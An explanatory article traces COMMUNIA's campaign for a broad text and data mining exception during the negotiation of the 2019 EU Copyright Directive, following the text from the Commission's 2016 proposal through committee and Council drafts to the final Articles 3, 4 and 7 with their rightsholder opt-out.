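# COMMUNIA's campaign on text and data mining in the 2019 EU Copyright Directive

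## Text mining, copyright and the Commission's 2016 proposal

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. Medical researchers use it to link genes to diseases across large numbers of journal articles, and companies use it to map patents or gauge opinion on social networks. Because the software usually has to copy what it analyses, mining can infringe copyright. In September 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a rule on mining. After more than two years of negotiation, the EU adopted a different set of rules in *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the DSM Directive). COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, had asked lawmakers to let anyone who may lawfully read a work also mine it, for any purpose. Article 3 of the directive gives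 that freedom to research and heritage institutions mining for scientific research. Article 4 covers all other mining, but lets rightsholders, the owners of the copyright or database right in a work or collection, opt out.

### How mining works, and where it copies

A mining project begins with collecting material from sources such as journals a university subscribes to, open repositories, proprietary databases or ordinary websites. The miner either has access already or has to ask for it. The software then copies the material. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the modernisation of EU copyright rules* (2016) describes two ways of doing this. A program can hold a temporary copy in a cache while it works, or build a permanent index of key elements to search later.

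The next step is to convert the articles to a common format, since some arrive as PDFs, which are designed for human readers, and others as XML, which marks up each part of a text for software. Someone then has to label the items of interest, such as the names of genes and drugs, and merge the articles into a corpus, the body of text on which the mining program runs. Publishers sell this preparation as part of their commercial offers, while university researchers tend to do it themselves, more often from PDFs. The analysis that follows may produce a chart, a summary or a previously unnoticed correlation. Afterwards, the researchers either keep the corpus so that others can check the result, or delete it.

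Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to allow or forbid copies, known as the right of reproduction. In *On the Eve of Web-Harvesting and Web-Archiving for Libraries in Greece*, Bottis, Papadopoulos and colleagues considered how each step of mining might infringe this right. Converting files into a machine-readable form may infringe it, and uploading the converted files to a platform may infringe it again. Extracting the data may also infringe it, depending on the software and what it extracts.

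Copyright protects original expression, not facts such as a boiling point or the name of a gene. A reader could note down such facts from a thousand articles without permission, but software that does the same job copies the articles, and copyright law restricts that copying. *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* (Margoni and Kretschmer, 2022) notes that in EU law even eleven consecutive words can be original enough for protection, and that the reproduction right extends to copies in a computer's cache. The eleven words come from *Infopaq*, a case about text mining in which a Danish media-monitoring firm scanned newspaper articles and searched them for keywords. The paper calls the combined effect a disguised "enclosure" of facts and data, since whoever controls the copying of the articles also controls machine access to the facts inside them.

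A program must hold a web page in memory, at least briefly, to read it. If a cache copy counts as a reproduction, mining by crawling websites probably does involve copying, and its legality depends on whether an exception covers the copy. The Commission's assessment, however, described crawling as one of several techniques that analyse content without making any copies.

The EU also has a second right that the United States lacks, the *sui generis* database right. Since 1996 it has protected the investment in assembling a database, whether or not anything in the database is original. The right's owner can forbid others to extract a substantial part of the contents, or to make repeated small extractions that together would rebuild a substantial part. A miner who extracts measurements from a chemistry database may therefore infringe the right even though no single measurement is protected and,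 as Bottis and colleagues noted, even without reproducing the original materials.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association of technology companies, argued in its *Position on Text and Data Mining* (2016) that mining a work to which someone has lawful access falls completely outside copyright and needs no permission. This position was hard to defend in a European court because the reproduction right is so broad. COMMUNIA's *Text and Data Mining* recorded both this view and the view that copyright covers mining. It took the conditional position that if copyright does cover mining, the EU needs an exception that allows it without the rightsholder's permission, and every member state must have that exception. This was the safer course for anyone who wanted to mine soon. However, as Margoni and Kretschmer later explained, a narrow exception for mining can be read as an official admission that mining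 is otherwise forbidden.

### The law before 2016

The rules in force came from the 2001 InfoSoc Directive, which harmonised copyright for the internet age. Its Article 5 contained a closed list of exceptions. *Copyright in the digital single market* (Madiega, 2018), a briefing for the European Parliament, explained that all but one were optional, so each member state could choose which of those to put into its own law.

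Article 5(1), the only mandatory exception, allowed temporary copies under several conditions. The copy had to be transient or incidental, and an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose had to be either transmission in a network by an intermediary or a lawful use of the work, and it could have no independent economic significance. Lawmakers wrote this with browsing and caching in mind. A page held in memory while a program counts its words could plausibly qualify, but a corpus that a university cleans, labels and stores for months could not, because it is not transient. COMMUNIA said only that Article 5(1) would "arguably" cover some of the acts involved in mining.

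To store a corpus, researchers had to rely on Article 5(3)(a), which let member states permit non-commercial copying for teaching illustration or scientific research. Member states applied this differently. The Commission found that the Netherlands had not adopted the exception. France applied it only to copying that served "to illustrate" research, which in practice excluded mining. Italy and Luxembourg allowed the copying of extracts, which is of little use to researchers who need whole articles. Only the United Kingdom had an exception written expressly for mining, and it covered only non-commercial research. A joint team in Amsterdam, Paris and Rome could therefore face three different rules for mining the same articles.

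Contracts were another obstacle, because a university's journal subscription might allow reading but exclude mining.

### COMMUNIA

COMMUNIA, the association that took up this question, began as a project funded by the Commission. According to Creative Commons' *COMMUNIA*, the project was a "thematic network" on the digital public domain, with more than 35 members from 21 countries, and first met in Turin on 28 September 2007. The Nexa Center at the Polytechnic of Turin coordinated it until February 2011. Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish member, dates the successor association to 2011, while the Nexa Center says it was incorporated in Belgium in the spring of 2012.

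COMMUNIA is a small body of activists, researchers and practitioners. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted ten institutional members in seven EU countries, one in the UK and two in the United States, and it also has individual members. It had no staff during the fight over the directive. According to its *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2024), a grant from Arcadia, the charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin, allowed it to hire people for the first time. The grant started in July 2022. Members also contribute money and work.

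COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain, which it defines to include both works without copyright protection and the freedoms that open licences and copyright exceptions create. Most of what people want to mine is under copyright, but a new exception for mining would enlarge the public domain as the association understands it. Its stated aim is to keep exclusive rights to "sensible proportions", mainly by changing EU law.

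The Commission invited COMMUNIA to a working group on text and data mining for scientific research, part of the 2013 "Licences for Europe" talks. COMMUNIA complained about the process in its *Open Letter regarding the Commission’s stakeholder dialogue on text and data mining*. Timothy Vollmer later presented the association's position paper on the 2016 proposal, in which it called the exception "much too narrowly defined". Paul Keller, who later became the association's president, wrote about the exception's effect on start-ups and other businesses.

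### What the Commission proposed

In *Towards a modern, more European copyright framework* (2015), the European Commission said it would consider legislation to let "public interest research organisations" mine content to which they had lawful access. It published its full proposal on 14 September 2016 as the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

Article 3 of the proposal required every member state to create an exception to copyright and the database right for text and data mining. The exception covered only copies and extractions that research organisations made to mine works for scientific research, and only if they had lawful access to those works.

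The proposal defined a research organisation as a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research, alone or together with teaching. It had to work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. A body did not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it could get preferential access to its results. Research organisations could use the exception in partnerships with companies and for research with a commercial purpose, but companies mining on their own account could not. If a university chemist and a drug company chemist subscribed to the same journal, the first could mine it without permission, while the second would still need a licence unless an older exception applied. COMMUNIA campaigned mainly against this restriction to research organisations.

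The proposal did not define "scientific research" or "lawful access", though a recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) gave subscriptions and open access licences as examples of lawful access. *EC's Proposal for the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market*, a commentary from CLARIN, a European network for language research, said this left it unclear whether lawful access covered the large amount of material that anyone can read online for free but that carries no licence for reuse.

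Under the proposal, any contractual provision contrary to the exception "shall be unenforceable". A publisher could still sell subscriptions with a clause against mining, but could not enforce it against a research organisation. This was the proposal's largest practical gain for universities, because it removed the obstacle that had remained even in countries with a generous research exception.

The proposal let publishers take measures to protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases, as long as these went no further than necessary. Scientific publishers already checked users' IP addresses, slowed down heavy downloading and used CAPTCHAs, and users had often challenged such measures. The proposal left the two sides to work out best practices, with encouragement from member states. CLARIN regretted that the exception did not override digital locks. A recital did say that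 such locks should not prevent anyone from enjoying the exception, but if a rightsholder offered no access, the remedy was for the member state to step in, not for the researcher to break the lock.

The recitals stated that rightsholders did not need to be compensated because the harm to them would be minimal. Article 3 did not specify how long a research organisation could keep its corpus. It covered only copying and extraction, so it gave no right to publish the corpus for others to use.

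### From proposal to law

A Commission proposal starts the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal on an equal footing, and it becomes law only once both approve the same text.

In Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) led work on the proposal. One of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's report and leads its negotiations, while "shadow" rapporteurs follow the work for the other political groups. Other committees give opinions. In early 2017, the Culture Committee's (CULT) draft opinion would have restricted mining further than the Commission's proposal, while the Internal Market Committee's (IMCO) draft would have allowed anyone to mine for any purpose. COMMUNIA's *The draft IMCO opinion is clear* (2017) welcomed the IMCO draft.

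The Council presidency, which rotates between governments every six months, is responsible for finding a compromise within the Council. Six governments held it between the proposal and the directive's adoption, and each took over a running draft. One such draft, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal (consolidated version) and state of play* (2017), notes that the institutions had hoped to finish before the end of that year where possible. Once Parliament and Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission behind closed doors in a trilogue to agree on a common text. After adoption, member states must write the directive into their national laws (transposition).

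The main dates and votes, most of them from the European Parliament's *Modernisation of European copyright rules*, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2016 | The Commission presents its proposal |
| 12 October 2016 | JURI appoints Therese Comodini Cachia (Malta) as rapporteur |
| June 2017 | Axel Voss (Germany) replaces her |
| 25 May 2018 | The Council agrees its position |
| June 2018 | JURI approves Voss's report |
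| July 2018 | The full Parliament refuses to open negotiations on that basis, by 318 votes to 278 with 31 abstentions |
| September 2018 | Parliament approves a revised position, by 438 votes to 226 with 39 abstentions |
| February 2019 | The trilogue negotiators reach a deal |
| March and April 2019 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the text |
| 7 June 2021 | Deadline for transposition |

The two plenary votes of 2018 are weak evidence of what members thought of mining, because the public quarrel was mostly about a new right for press publishers and the duty of platforms such as YouTube to control what their users upload. Mining attracted far less attention, as Margoni and Kretschmer observed, although its rules changed a good deal in the meantime.

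## Who should be allowed to mine, and for what purpose

COMMUNIA had argued for free mining for several years before the Commission made its proposal. When the Commission raised the subject in a 2013 public consultation on copyright, COMMUNIA answered, by its own later summary, that mining is an extension of the right to read, and that copyright does not and should not cover the search for facts in texts and data. On this view, nobody should need a contract, licence or fee to mine, and technical locks should not prevent it. When the consultation closed in March 2014, COMMUNIA (2014) also asked for an "open norm", a flexible exception to supplement the EU's closed list.

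In a March 2015 policy paper, COMMUNIA (2015) applied the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine" to researchers, arguing that they should be able to analyse all the information available to them. COMMUNIA also asked the EU to make every copyright exception mandatory and open to all users, and to abolish the database right. Others used the slogan too, and the European Commission recorded it as researchers' general aim.

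### COMMUNIA's case for a broad exception

A draft of the Commission's impact assessment leaked in August 2016. In *Copyright Reform* (2016), COMMUNIA complained that rightsholder groups had hijacked the whole reform. Its position paper on the proposal itself, which Vollmer presented, was more measured. It welcomed a mandatory exception that contracts could not override but objected to two restrictions.

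The Commission reserved the mining exception for research organisations. This left out companies, but also journalists, citizen scientists, social enterprises, civil society groups and cultural heritage institutions. They would all need licences, but a data start-up that wants to mine a large part of the web cannot buy one, because no one sells such a licence. IFLA (2017), the international federation of library associations, similarly said in a handout that the open internet, not the output of scientific publishers, was the most widely used "database" for mining.

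The other restriction concerned purpose. COMMUNIA feared that the undefined term "scientific research" would exclude journalistic investigations and market research. The association therefore asked for two amendments to Article 3, one to let anyone mine and another to allow any purpose. It needed both because, if lawmakers had only added newspapers to the list of beneficiaries, reporters would still have had to show that their investigations counted as scientific research.

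The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2017), a German research institute, agreed that mining was useful well beyond universities, with the same high potential for start-ups, journalists and information intermediaries as for science. But it doubted that an isolated copyright rule was the right way to regulate mining, because it expected such a rule to fragment the law further.

COMMUNIA also argued that the Commission had simply assumed a broad exception would harm publishers more than it would benefit everyone else. Publishers sold mining licences mainly to biotechnology and life-science companies. Under a broad exception, they would still control access to their journals, and they could include mining in the price of an access licence and sell services that make mining easier. In its position paper, COMMUNIA accepted that publishers might lose a little, since changing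 their licences would cost them something, but expected the gains to start-ups and public interest groups to offset this.

### The case for a narrow exception

The European Commission had compared four options, besides doing nothing:

| Option | Who could mine without permission | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks between publishers and researchers | No change in the law | No change in the law |
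| 2. Non-commercial exception | Anyone with lawful access | Non-commercial scientific research |
| 3. Research organisations (chosen) | Research organisations with lawful access | Scientific research, commercial or not |
| 4. All researchers | Anyone with lawful access, including companies | Scientific research, commercial or not |

Even the broadest option covered only scientific research. The Commission therefore never assessed what COMMUNIA was asking for, which included journalism and market research.

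The Commission rejected the non-commercial exception because universities often work with companies. In the EU's Seventh Framework Programme for research, about 34 per cent of consortia combined non-commercial bodies with at least one for-profit partner, and these consortia received roughly 67 per cent of the EU funding. A rule that depended on the purpose of the research would have left many of them unsure whether they could mine, so the Commission chose to restrict who could use the exception instead.

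The Commission left companies out of the exception because it saw no evidence that they had a problem. Universities had complained about legal uncertainty, but life-science companies had generally not asked the Commission to act. They already bought mining licences, often in packages with structured data and direct feeds into their own databases. An exception for companies would have disrupted a working market and forced publishers to renegotiate many contracts.

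Scientific publishers opposed any exception. Their trade body, the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM), argued in 2015 that licences already gave miners legal certainty and that exceptions would weaken the incentive to invest in high-quality content, according to the association of European research libraries (LIBER, 2016).

Publishers could point to some progress with licences. In 2013 thirteen of them promised to include non-commercial mining in university subscriptions at no extra cost. STM told the European Commission that, by the end of 2015, licensed users could mine about half of STM journal content through Crossref, a shared service. Demand also seemed low. In one survey, only about 15 per cent of publishers in the UK had received mining requests between 2014 and mid-2015. Licences let publishers limit how fast and how much a program downloads,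 which they considered necessary to protect their servers and prevent piracy.

On the day the Commission published its proposal, STM (2016), whose members produced more than 60 per cent of the world's research articles, called the term "lawful access" too vague. It warned that the term could cover copying rented or deposited material, or even illegally hosted articles. STM also objected to the exception covering commercial use. It proposed to require the rightsholder's consent as well as lawful access. This would have defeated the purpose of the exception, since a miner who has consent does not need an exception.

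At a European Parliament hearing in March 2017, publishers' representatives said there was no evidence that further mandatory exceptions were needed (Ermert 2017, *Mining Is The New Reading*). STM's counsel, Carlo Lavizzari, said that mining cost researchers nothing extra. He said that those who wanted more exceptions to make information and data accessible "sit in Palo Alto", in Silicon Valley.

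Publishers disagreed about a copyright exception for mining. Frontiers, an open-access publisher, urged legislators in its *Frontiers position statement* (2017) to support one. It had less at stake, because open-access licences generally allow mining anyway.

The Culture Committee (CULT) took up several of the rightsholders' concerns. Its draft opinion of February 2017, which COMMUNIA quoted in *Culture Committee Doubles Down on Restricting Research Opportunities in the EU*, proposed compensating rightsholders on the grounds that a mandatory exception would force them to invest in making mining technically possible, and that this harmed them enough to justify payment. The draft also required research organisations to destroy their copies after the research, to prevent them from spreading, and allowed rightsholders to check users' identities where their systems were at risk. The final opinion,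 which the committee voted on in July 2017, let member states choose whether to provide compensation and kept the duty to delete copies.

### COMMUNIA and the 2017 committee drafts

COMMUNIA criticized CULT's proposals on destroying the corpus and on compensation. It argued that nobody could check researchers' results if the corpus were destroyed, and that copyright law already gave researchers reason to keep it secure. It also saw "zero evidence" of harm that would justify compensation, because anyone using the exception would already have lawful access. CULT had also specified that "scientific research" included the human sciences. Vollmer dismissed this change as pointless, and it did add little, since the Commission had already read the term that way.

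The Internal Market Committee's (IMCO) rapporteur, Stihler, removed both restrictions that COMMUNIA opposed and added that technical locks could not block permitted mining. The draft gave the exception to anyone "with lawful access to mine content", and the only change COMMUNIA wanted to the wording was to delete "mine". A publisher could have used that word to argue that a subscriber was entitled to read an article but not to mine it. The draft opinion of the Industry Committee (ITRE) also supported mining by anyone for any purpose, and COMMUNIA particularly welcomed its statement that rightsholders needed no separate compensation.

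The draft that mattered most came from the lead committee, Legal Affairs (JURI). Therese Comodini Cachia, its rapporteur, proposed in March 2017 to let any person with lawful access mine, as long as the copies served only that purpose. She added two ideas that COMMUNIA had not put forward in its position paper:

- Publishers of research material would have to supply datasets for mining to research organisations without lawful access. Member states could let them charge for this, but only in relation to the cost of formatting the data.
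- Each member state would designate a secure facility to store mined datasets, so that others could verify the results.

In *European Parliament legal affairs committee pushes for strong exception*, COMMUNIA called the amendments on mining "quite positive", though it wanted the right to obtain datasets to extend beyond research organisations. Unlike CULT's duty to delete, the storage facility preserved the evidence, and it addressed the worry about leaks by controlling who could see the copies.

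Three of the four committees' drafts gave COMMUNIA the broad exception it wanted. This success was fragile because a draft is only the rapporteur's opening text. In June 2017, Axel Voss, who supported a limited exception, replaced Comodini Cachia as rapporteur.

In September 2017 COMMUNIA and 20 other organisations, including universities, libraries, start-ups and internet service providers, wrote to members of Parliament asking them to broaden the exception. In the letter, which COMMUNIA quoted in *New Estonian council compromise proposal*, they warned that Europe would slow down public and private research just as China, Singapore, Australia and the United States were removing obstacles to mining. They claimed that a broad exception would cause no economic harm and would even enlarge the market for scientific publications.

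A second letter followed in March 2018, this time to the Legal Affairs Committee and with 27 organisations. It made more specific requests, which COMMUNIA listed in *Proposed Council compromise on TDM*. The signatories asked the committee to let anyone mine, to keep the rule that contracts could not override the exception, and to make clear that technical locks could not override it either. They also asked for secure storage of datasets for later verification, much as Comodini Cachia had proposed.

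### Would a broad exception cost rightsholders revenue?

Scientific publishers earn most of their money from subscriptions, which a mining exception would barely affect. Universities and other public interest research organisations provided around 70 per cent of publishers' global revenue, and they would still have had to pay for access under every option. The European Commission found no separate market for mining licences among universities, and no significant rise in subscription prices where publishers had begun to include mining. These findings weaken CULT's argument for compensation, at least for the research organisations that the proposal covered.

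STM estimated that the European market for commercial mining would be worth more than €56 million by 2019, and two major publishers alone had 302 mining licences with life-science companies. Both figures came from the publishing industry. The €56 million was a forecast for the whole market, and an exception would have removed only part of it. Companies would probably have kept paying for converted formats and data feeds, but they would no longer have had to pay for permission to mine, so the licence packages would have been less valuable. The Commission expected a "considerable negative effect" on the licensing market but did not quantify it.

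COMMUNIA replied that publishers could include the price of mining in what they charged for access. This reply drew on the same assessment, but the Commission was less sure of the point than COMMUNIA suggested. It was confident that newspaper publishers could raise their fees in this way for research organisations. For commercial customers, it wrote only that publishers might try to recover their losses through higher fees, and that it was "not clear" whether they would succeed. If publishers did recover everything, their customers as a group would pay about as much as before, so the companies that COMMUNIA wanted to help would avoid negotiating for permission but save little money.

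Owners of websites that anyone can read for free also have no access fee in which to include the price of mining. COMMUNIA's start-ups wanted to mine these sites. The Commission considered the effect on freely available content marginal and did not examine it. Most owners of such sites probably had no mining income to lose in 2016, but a broad exception would have prevented them from ever charging for mining.

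The claim in the September 2017 letter that a broad exception would do no economic harm was therefore too strong. In its own position paper, COMMUNIA had been willing to accept a small loss. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the known losses would have fallen mainly on publishers' sales to companies, and nobody had shown how large they would be.

### Does a narrow exception reduce research and innovation?

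There was good evidence that licensing held universities back. LIBER complained that licences could take months or years to negotiate, that many forbade crawling, and that some publishers made individual researchers accept click-through terms they could change at any time. In the case studies the European Commission cited, permission to mine 3,000 articles from 75 publishers cost between £3,399 and £18,630, or roughly £45 to £250 per publisher.

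University College London put the annual cost of checking licences at up to £500,000. LIBER, citing an unnamed member, put it at up to €0.68 million per university. These are probably the same estimate, since the sums are about equal at 2015 exchange rates and both assume ten or more extra staff. Even the Commission's narrow exception would have removed these costs, so they are a reason to have an exception for universities but do not help to decide whether companies and journalists should have one.

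The same limitation applies to the most ambitious study of the question. *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2015) compared 42 large economies between 1992 and 2014. For each year, it measured the share of each country's journal articles in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, that had "data mining" as a topic. It also classified each country's law by whether an academic with lawful access could mine without the rightsholder's consent. It put most EU countries in the "not allowed" group and the United States in "probably allowed".

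Data mining was the subject of 0.54 of every thousand articles in the "not allowed" group and 1.64 in the "probably allowed" group. The gap was about 1.5 per thousand after controls for income, population, the rule of law and total research output. A later version of the paper, *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021), reached the same conclusion and described it as the first empirical evidence that intellectual property can impede innovation in some circumstances.

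It is hard to know how much of this large gap is due to copyright. The United States, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea, all in the "probably allowed" group for some or all of the period, differ from most of Europe in many other ways. Handke and colleagues had no usable data on research funding for mining or on academic culture. Their count also includes articles about mining methods, which may not have involved copying any protected text. But in a simple count of publications on mining, cited by the Commission, EU countries were ahead of North America, with 28.2 per cent of the world total compared with 20.9 per cent.

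Countries that definitely allowed mining averaged only 0.60 per thousand, hardly more than the "not allowed" group, although they should have had the highest average. However, their average came from just six observations, five from Japan (2010 to 2014) and one from the UK (2014), and the authors reasonably replied that such recent laws had had little time to have an effect. The high figures came from countries with flexible rules such as American fair use, under which courts weigh each case. If anything, this supports the open norm that COMMUNIA requested in 2014 more than it supports a specific exception for mining.

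The study also found less mining research where the rule of law was stronger, and suggested that effective enforcement of strict copyright was the cause. The 2015 figures do not support this explanation. The association was almost as strong in "probably allowed" countries, where there was much less to enforce, so something other than copyright may explain it.

There was less evidence on how much a broader exception would add. The Commission expected research organisations to gain about as much from an exception limited to them as from one covering all researchers. Their gain depended on how "research organisation" was defined. Wolters Kluwer's *The Commission's proposed TDM exception*, a legal blog post from September 2016, pointed out that companies in public-private partnerships commonly receive the commercial rights to the results. If this counted as preferential access for a company with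 decisive influence, many partnerships would lose the exception the Commission had designed for them. Letting anyone mine for research would have avoided this problem.

The Commission relied heavily on the fact that companies had not complained. But the companies it had in mind were mostly drug and life-science firms, which could buy licences for the journals they needed. Their silence is weak evidence about start-ups that wanted to mine the web. Without an exception, those start-ups often had to mine without knowing whether it was legal, or not mine at all. This was COMMUNIA's best argument, although COMMUNIA had no estimate of how much work was being lost.

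Parliament's own advisers also favoured a broader rule. The Legal Affairs Committee requested a study of the proposal under EU and international law for a workshop in February 2018, four months before it approved Voss's report. In that study, *The Exception for Text and Data Mining (TDM) in the Proposed Directive* (2018), Christophe Geiger, Giancarlo Frosio and Oleksandr Bulayenko concluded that the EU needed a mandatory exception that was not confined to research organisations, according to CREATe's *Study published on the legal aspects of Copyright Directive* (2018). They also considered adding an "open clause" to the EU's list of exceptions, which was close to COMMUNIA's open norm. A European Parliament briefing (2018) warned that an unduly narrow exception could stifle innovation by businesses as well as research organisations. These were legal and policy judgements, and did not measure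 how much research or business a narrow exception would prevent.

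## How the opt-out entered the law, and how COMMUNIA judged it

With Voss as rapporteur, Parliament was less likely to adopt the broad exception COMMUNIA wanted. The member states made the next attempt to open mining to companies and journalists. They proposed a second exception that anyone could use for any purpose, unless the rightsholder had opted out. COMMUNIA had not asked for an opt-out, and its opinion of the idea depended heavily on the draft.

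### The member states' optional exception

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*, a 2019 blog post by the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, traces the second exception to "a proposal by the Dutch delegation". Margoni and Kretschmer repeat this and cite his post. This account omits four other governments. The Austrian parliament's register of EU documents lists a paper of 31 October 2017 in which the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, Finland and Slovakia jointly proposed an "additional and optional exception" for mining. The Dutch are named first in the title and may have written the paper.

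Estonia, which then held the Council presidency, took up the idea in its draft of 28 November 2017. The draft kept the mandatory exception for scientific research and let each member state decide whether to add the new one. The new exception covered anyone with lawful access, but only for temporary copies that were an "integral part" of the mining process. Rightsholders could opt out by contract, by a unilateral declaration (for example in machine-readable metadata), or by technical means. The draft's ban on contract terms that override an exception did not cover this one, so a rightsholder could have prohibited mining through a clause in a subscription contract. In December the presidency moved the new exception into its own article, Article 3a.

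The presidency presented the exception as a remedy for uncertainty about temporary copies. It wrote that companies and public bodies used mining widely, for government services, business decisions and new technologies. However, they could not be sure that their copies met every condition of Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive. The Council's note of 13 December 2017 gave the example of mining public web pages without making any permanent copies. The presidency also wanted rightsholders to remain able to license mining that fell outside the existing exceptions and the new research exception. Several delegations supported the main idea, and a couple opposed it.

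COMMUNIA called the draft "weak sauce" in *The Estonian Presidency's new (and optional) TDM exception*. It objected that Article 5(1) arguably already covered the copies the new exception would allow, that member states could ignore the exception, and that rightsholders could cancel it with a contract or a technical lock. Unless the EU let everyone mine for any purpose, COMMUNIA wrote, "we would be better off with the existing situation".

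The first of these objections was the weakest. Article 3a left out Article 5(1)'s condition that a copy have no independent economic significance, so a start-up whose temporary copies fed a commercial product might have qualified under Article 3a but not under Article 5(1). The other two objections were sound, but they showed only that the exception would achieve little. COMMUNIA did not explain why it would leave miners worse off. One possible reason is that an exception with an opt-out implies that miners need a licence wherever a rightsholder has opted out, but the draft expressly preserved Article 5(1) for mining that met its conditions.

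The European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), a coalition backed by start-ups, British university libraries and the software industry association BSA, wanted much the same exception as COMMUNIA but reacted differently to the Estonian text. EARE (2017) welcomed it as a first step in the right direction, while asking for a mandatory exception and objecting to the opt-out.

Under the Bulgarian presidency, which began in January 2018, some delegations wanted to restrict Article 3a further, for instance to works that anyone can read online for free. Most opposed this, according to the Council's note of 23 April 2018, so Article 3a stayed as it was. COMMUNIA called the text a "weak compromise" that would add to the differences between national laws. On 25 May the member states approved a negotiating position in which Article 3a remained optional and limited to temporary copies.

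### Voss's first draft

The day before, Voss had written a more generous text. His *Draft compromise amendments on Text and data mining* (2018) required every member state to let anyone mine works lawfully available online, for any purpose, unless the rightsholder had opted out in a machine-readable format. The copies did not have to be temporary, but miners had to delete any they no longer needed for mining. Press publishers could opt out by listing their websites at a central point online.

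Voss proposed that a licence allowing a customer to copy from a work would also allow mining, unless the parties agreed otherwise and the rightsholder reserved mining in a machine-readable format. Research organisations and heritage institutions would have a separate exception that contracts could not override.

COMMUNIA responded on 4 June in *Can Voss salvage the text and data mining exception?* It still preferred a simple exception for everyone, but thought Voss's version "may be the closest we can get to such an approach". It favoured this version over the Council's text because every member state would have to adopt the exception, and because software could detect the opt-outs, which would let people mine the web on a large scale.

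COMMUNIA suggested extending the special arrangement for press publishers to all rightsholders, who would register their opt-outs at the central point in machine-readable form so that miners could easily respect them. A start-up would then not have needed to look for a notice on every site it visited. A list of websites would have worked less well for a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites.

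COMMUNIA mainly criticised the wording of the research exception, which covered works to which an institution had "acquired" lawful access. It called "acquired" a possible "poison pill" because a court might read it as requiring a licence. It quoted the condition that research be not-for-profit but did not object to it, although the Commission's proposal had no such limit.

Voss withdrew the draft within two weeks and circulated a second version that followed the Council's position. On 8 June, COMMUNIA and 23 other organisations protested in a letter that EARE published as *24 organisations urge Rapporteur Axel Voss MEP* (2018). "We fail to understand your decision to pull your first draft", they wrote. They argued that an optional exception would divide the single market and hinder cross-border research, and that limiting it to temporary copies would make it useless for most miners.

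COMMUNIA signed the letter as part of an unusual alliance that included University College London, LIBER, the League of European Research Universities and the European University Association, as well as BSA, DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA, an association that represents Google, Facebook and Amazon. At the end of the letter, the signatories asked for a mandatory exception for everyone with lawful access, but they also urged Voss to return to his first draft, which had an opt-out.

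### From "may" to "shall"

After Parliament refused to open negotiations in July, members could table new amendments. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch liberal, proposed a broad mandatory exception, supported by 49 other members, according to EARE's *European innovators call on the European Parliament* (2018). Parliament did not adopt it, and its position of 12 September kept Article 3a optional, as the Council's comparison of the two texts shows. Parliament gave a different reason for the exception, "to encourage innovation also in the private sector", and let rightsholders opt out by any express reservation, including a machine-readable one. COMMUNIA's summary of the two texts suggests that Parliament also left out the Council's restriction to temporary copies.

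Both institutions went into the trilogue with an optional exception. The Commission then asked them to make it mandatory so that national laws would not diverge. The member states' ambassadors discussed this on 23 November 2018. According to the Council's note of 17 January 2019, Parliament wanted time for "further internal reflections". Romania, which by then held the Council presidency, asked the member states for permission to accept the change "in case the EP requests such change". The Commission raised the matter first, although Parliament, which Hugenholtz credits with making the exception mandatory, may well have made the final request.

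Supporters of a broader exception kept writing letters in the meantime. LIBER's *Europe Needs A Broad & Mandatory TDM Exception* (2018) reproduces one from 13 November, in which 14 signatories asked the negotiators to make Article 3a mandatory and objected to the limit on temporary copies. They accepted the opt-out and listed the protection of works by machine-readable tools among the benefits of a mandatory exception. COMMUNIA did not sign, but this is weak evidence that it disagreed, since BSA and University College London, which had signed in June, did not sign either, and national technology associations made up much of the list.

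COMMUNIA did sign the next letter, dated 15 January 2019, as CREATe's *European research orgs. call for mandatory TDM exception* (2019) reported. The letter asked negotiators to replace "may" with "shall" in the first paragraph of Article 3a. COMMUNIA and 14 others repeated the request on 11 February in the *Open Letter to the trilogue negotiators on a mandatory TDM exception* (2019), published by Allied for Startups.

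Two days later the negotiators reached a deal that made Article 3a mandatory and kept the opt-out. COMMUNIA and its allies had asked for the article to be mandatory, but the Commission had made the same request inside the negotiations before the January letter. The letters may have helped to persuade Parliament or some governments, but there is no direct evidence that they did. COMMUNIA also cannot take credit for machine-readable opt-outs, which were in the Estonian and Voss drafts before it praised them. The negotiators did not adopt the central register, the one feature of the opt-out that COMMUNIA had tried to extend.

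### The final Articles 3, 4 and 7

The adopted directive renumbered Article 3a as Article 4. The exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 both cover copying and extraction and require lawful access, which includes access to content that anyone can read online for free.

Article 3 extends the Commission's research exception to cultural heritage institutions. Those who use it may store their copies securely and keep them for research, including to verify results. Rightsholders cannot opt out of the exception. As in the proposal, they also cannot override it by contract, a rule now in Article 7. But the exception applies only with lawful access, and a publisher can still refuse to sell a subscription. Szkalej (2025) argues in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?* that the lawful access requirement can restrict research or even make the exception inoperable.

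Article 4 lets anyone mine text and data for any purpose, including profit, and keep copies for as long as the mining requires. This exception does not apply if the rightsholder has reserved mining expressly and "in an appropriate manner". Article 7 does not stop contracts from overriding the exception.

Recital 18 explains what counts as an appropriate way to opt out. For content that is publicly available online, a rightsholder has to use machine-readable means, and the recital gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. In other cases, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. Terms and conditions are an awkward example because they are usually written for people. A crawler can easily follow a standard signal in a site's metadata, but it may miss a sentence in a legal notice. Whether such terms count as machine-readable later became important for opt-outs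 from AI training.

### An example with three miners

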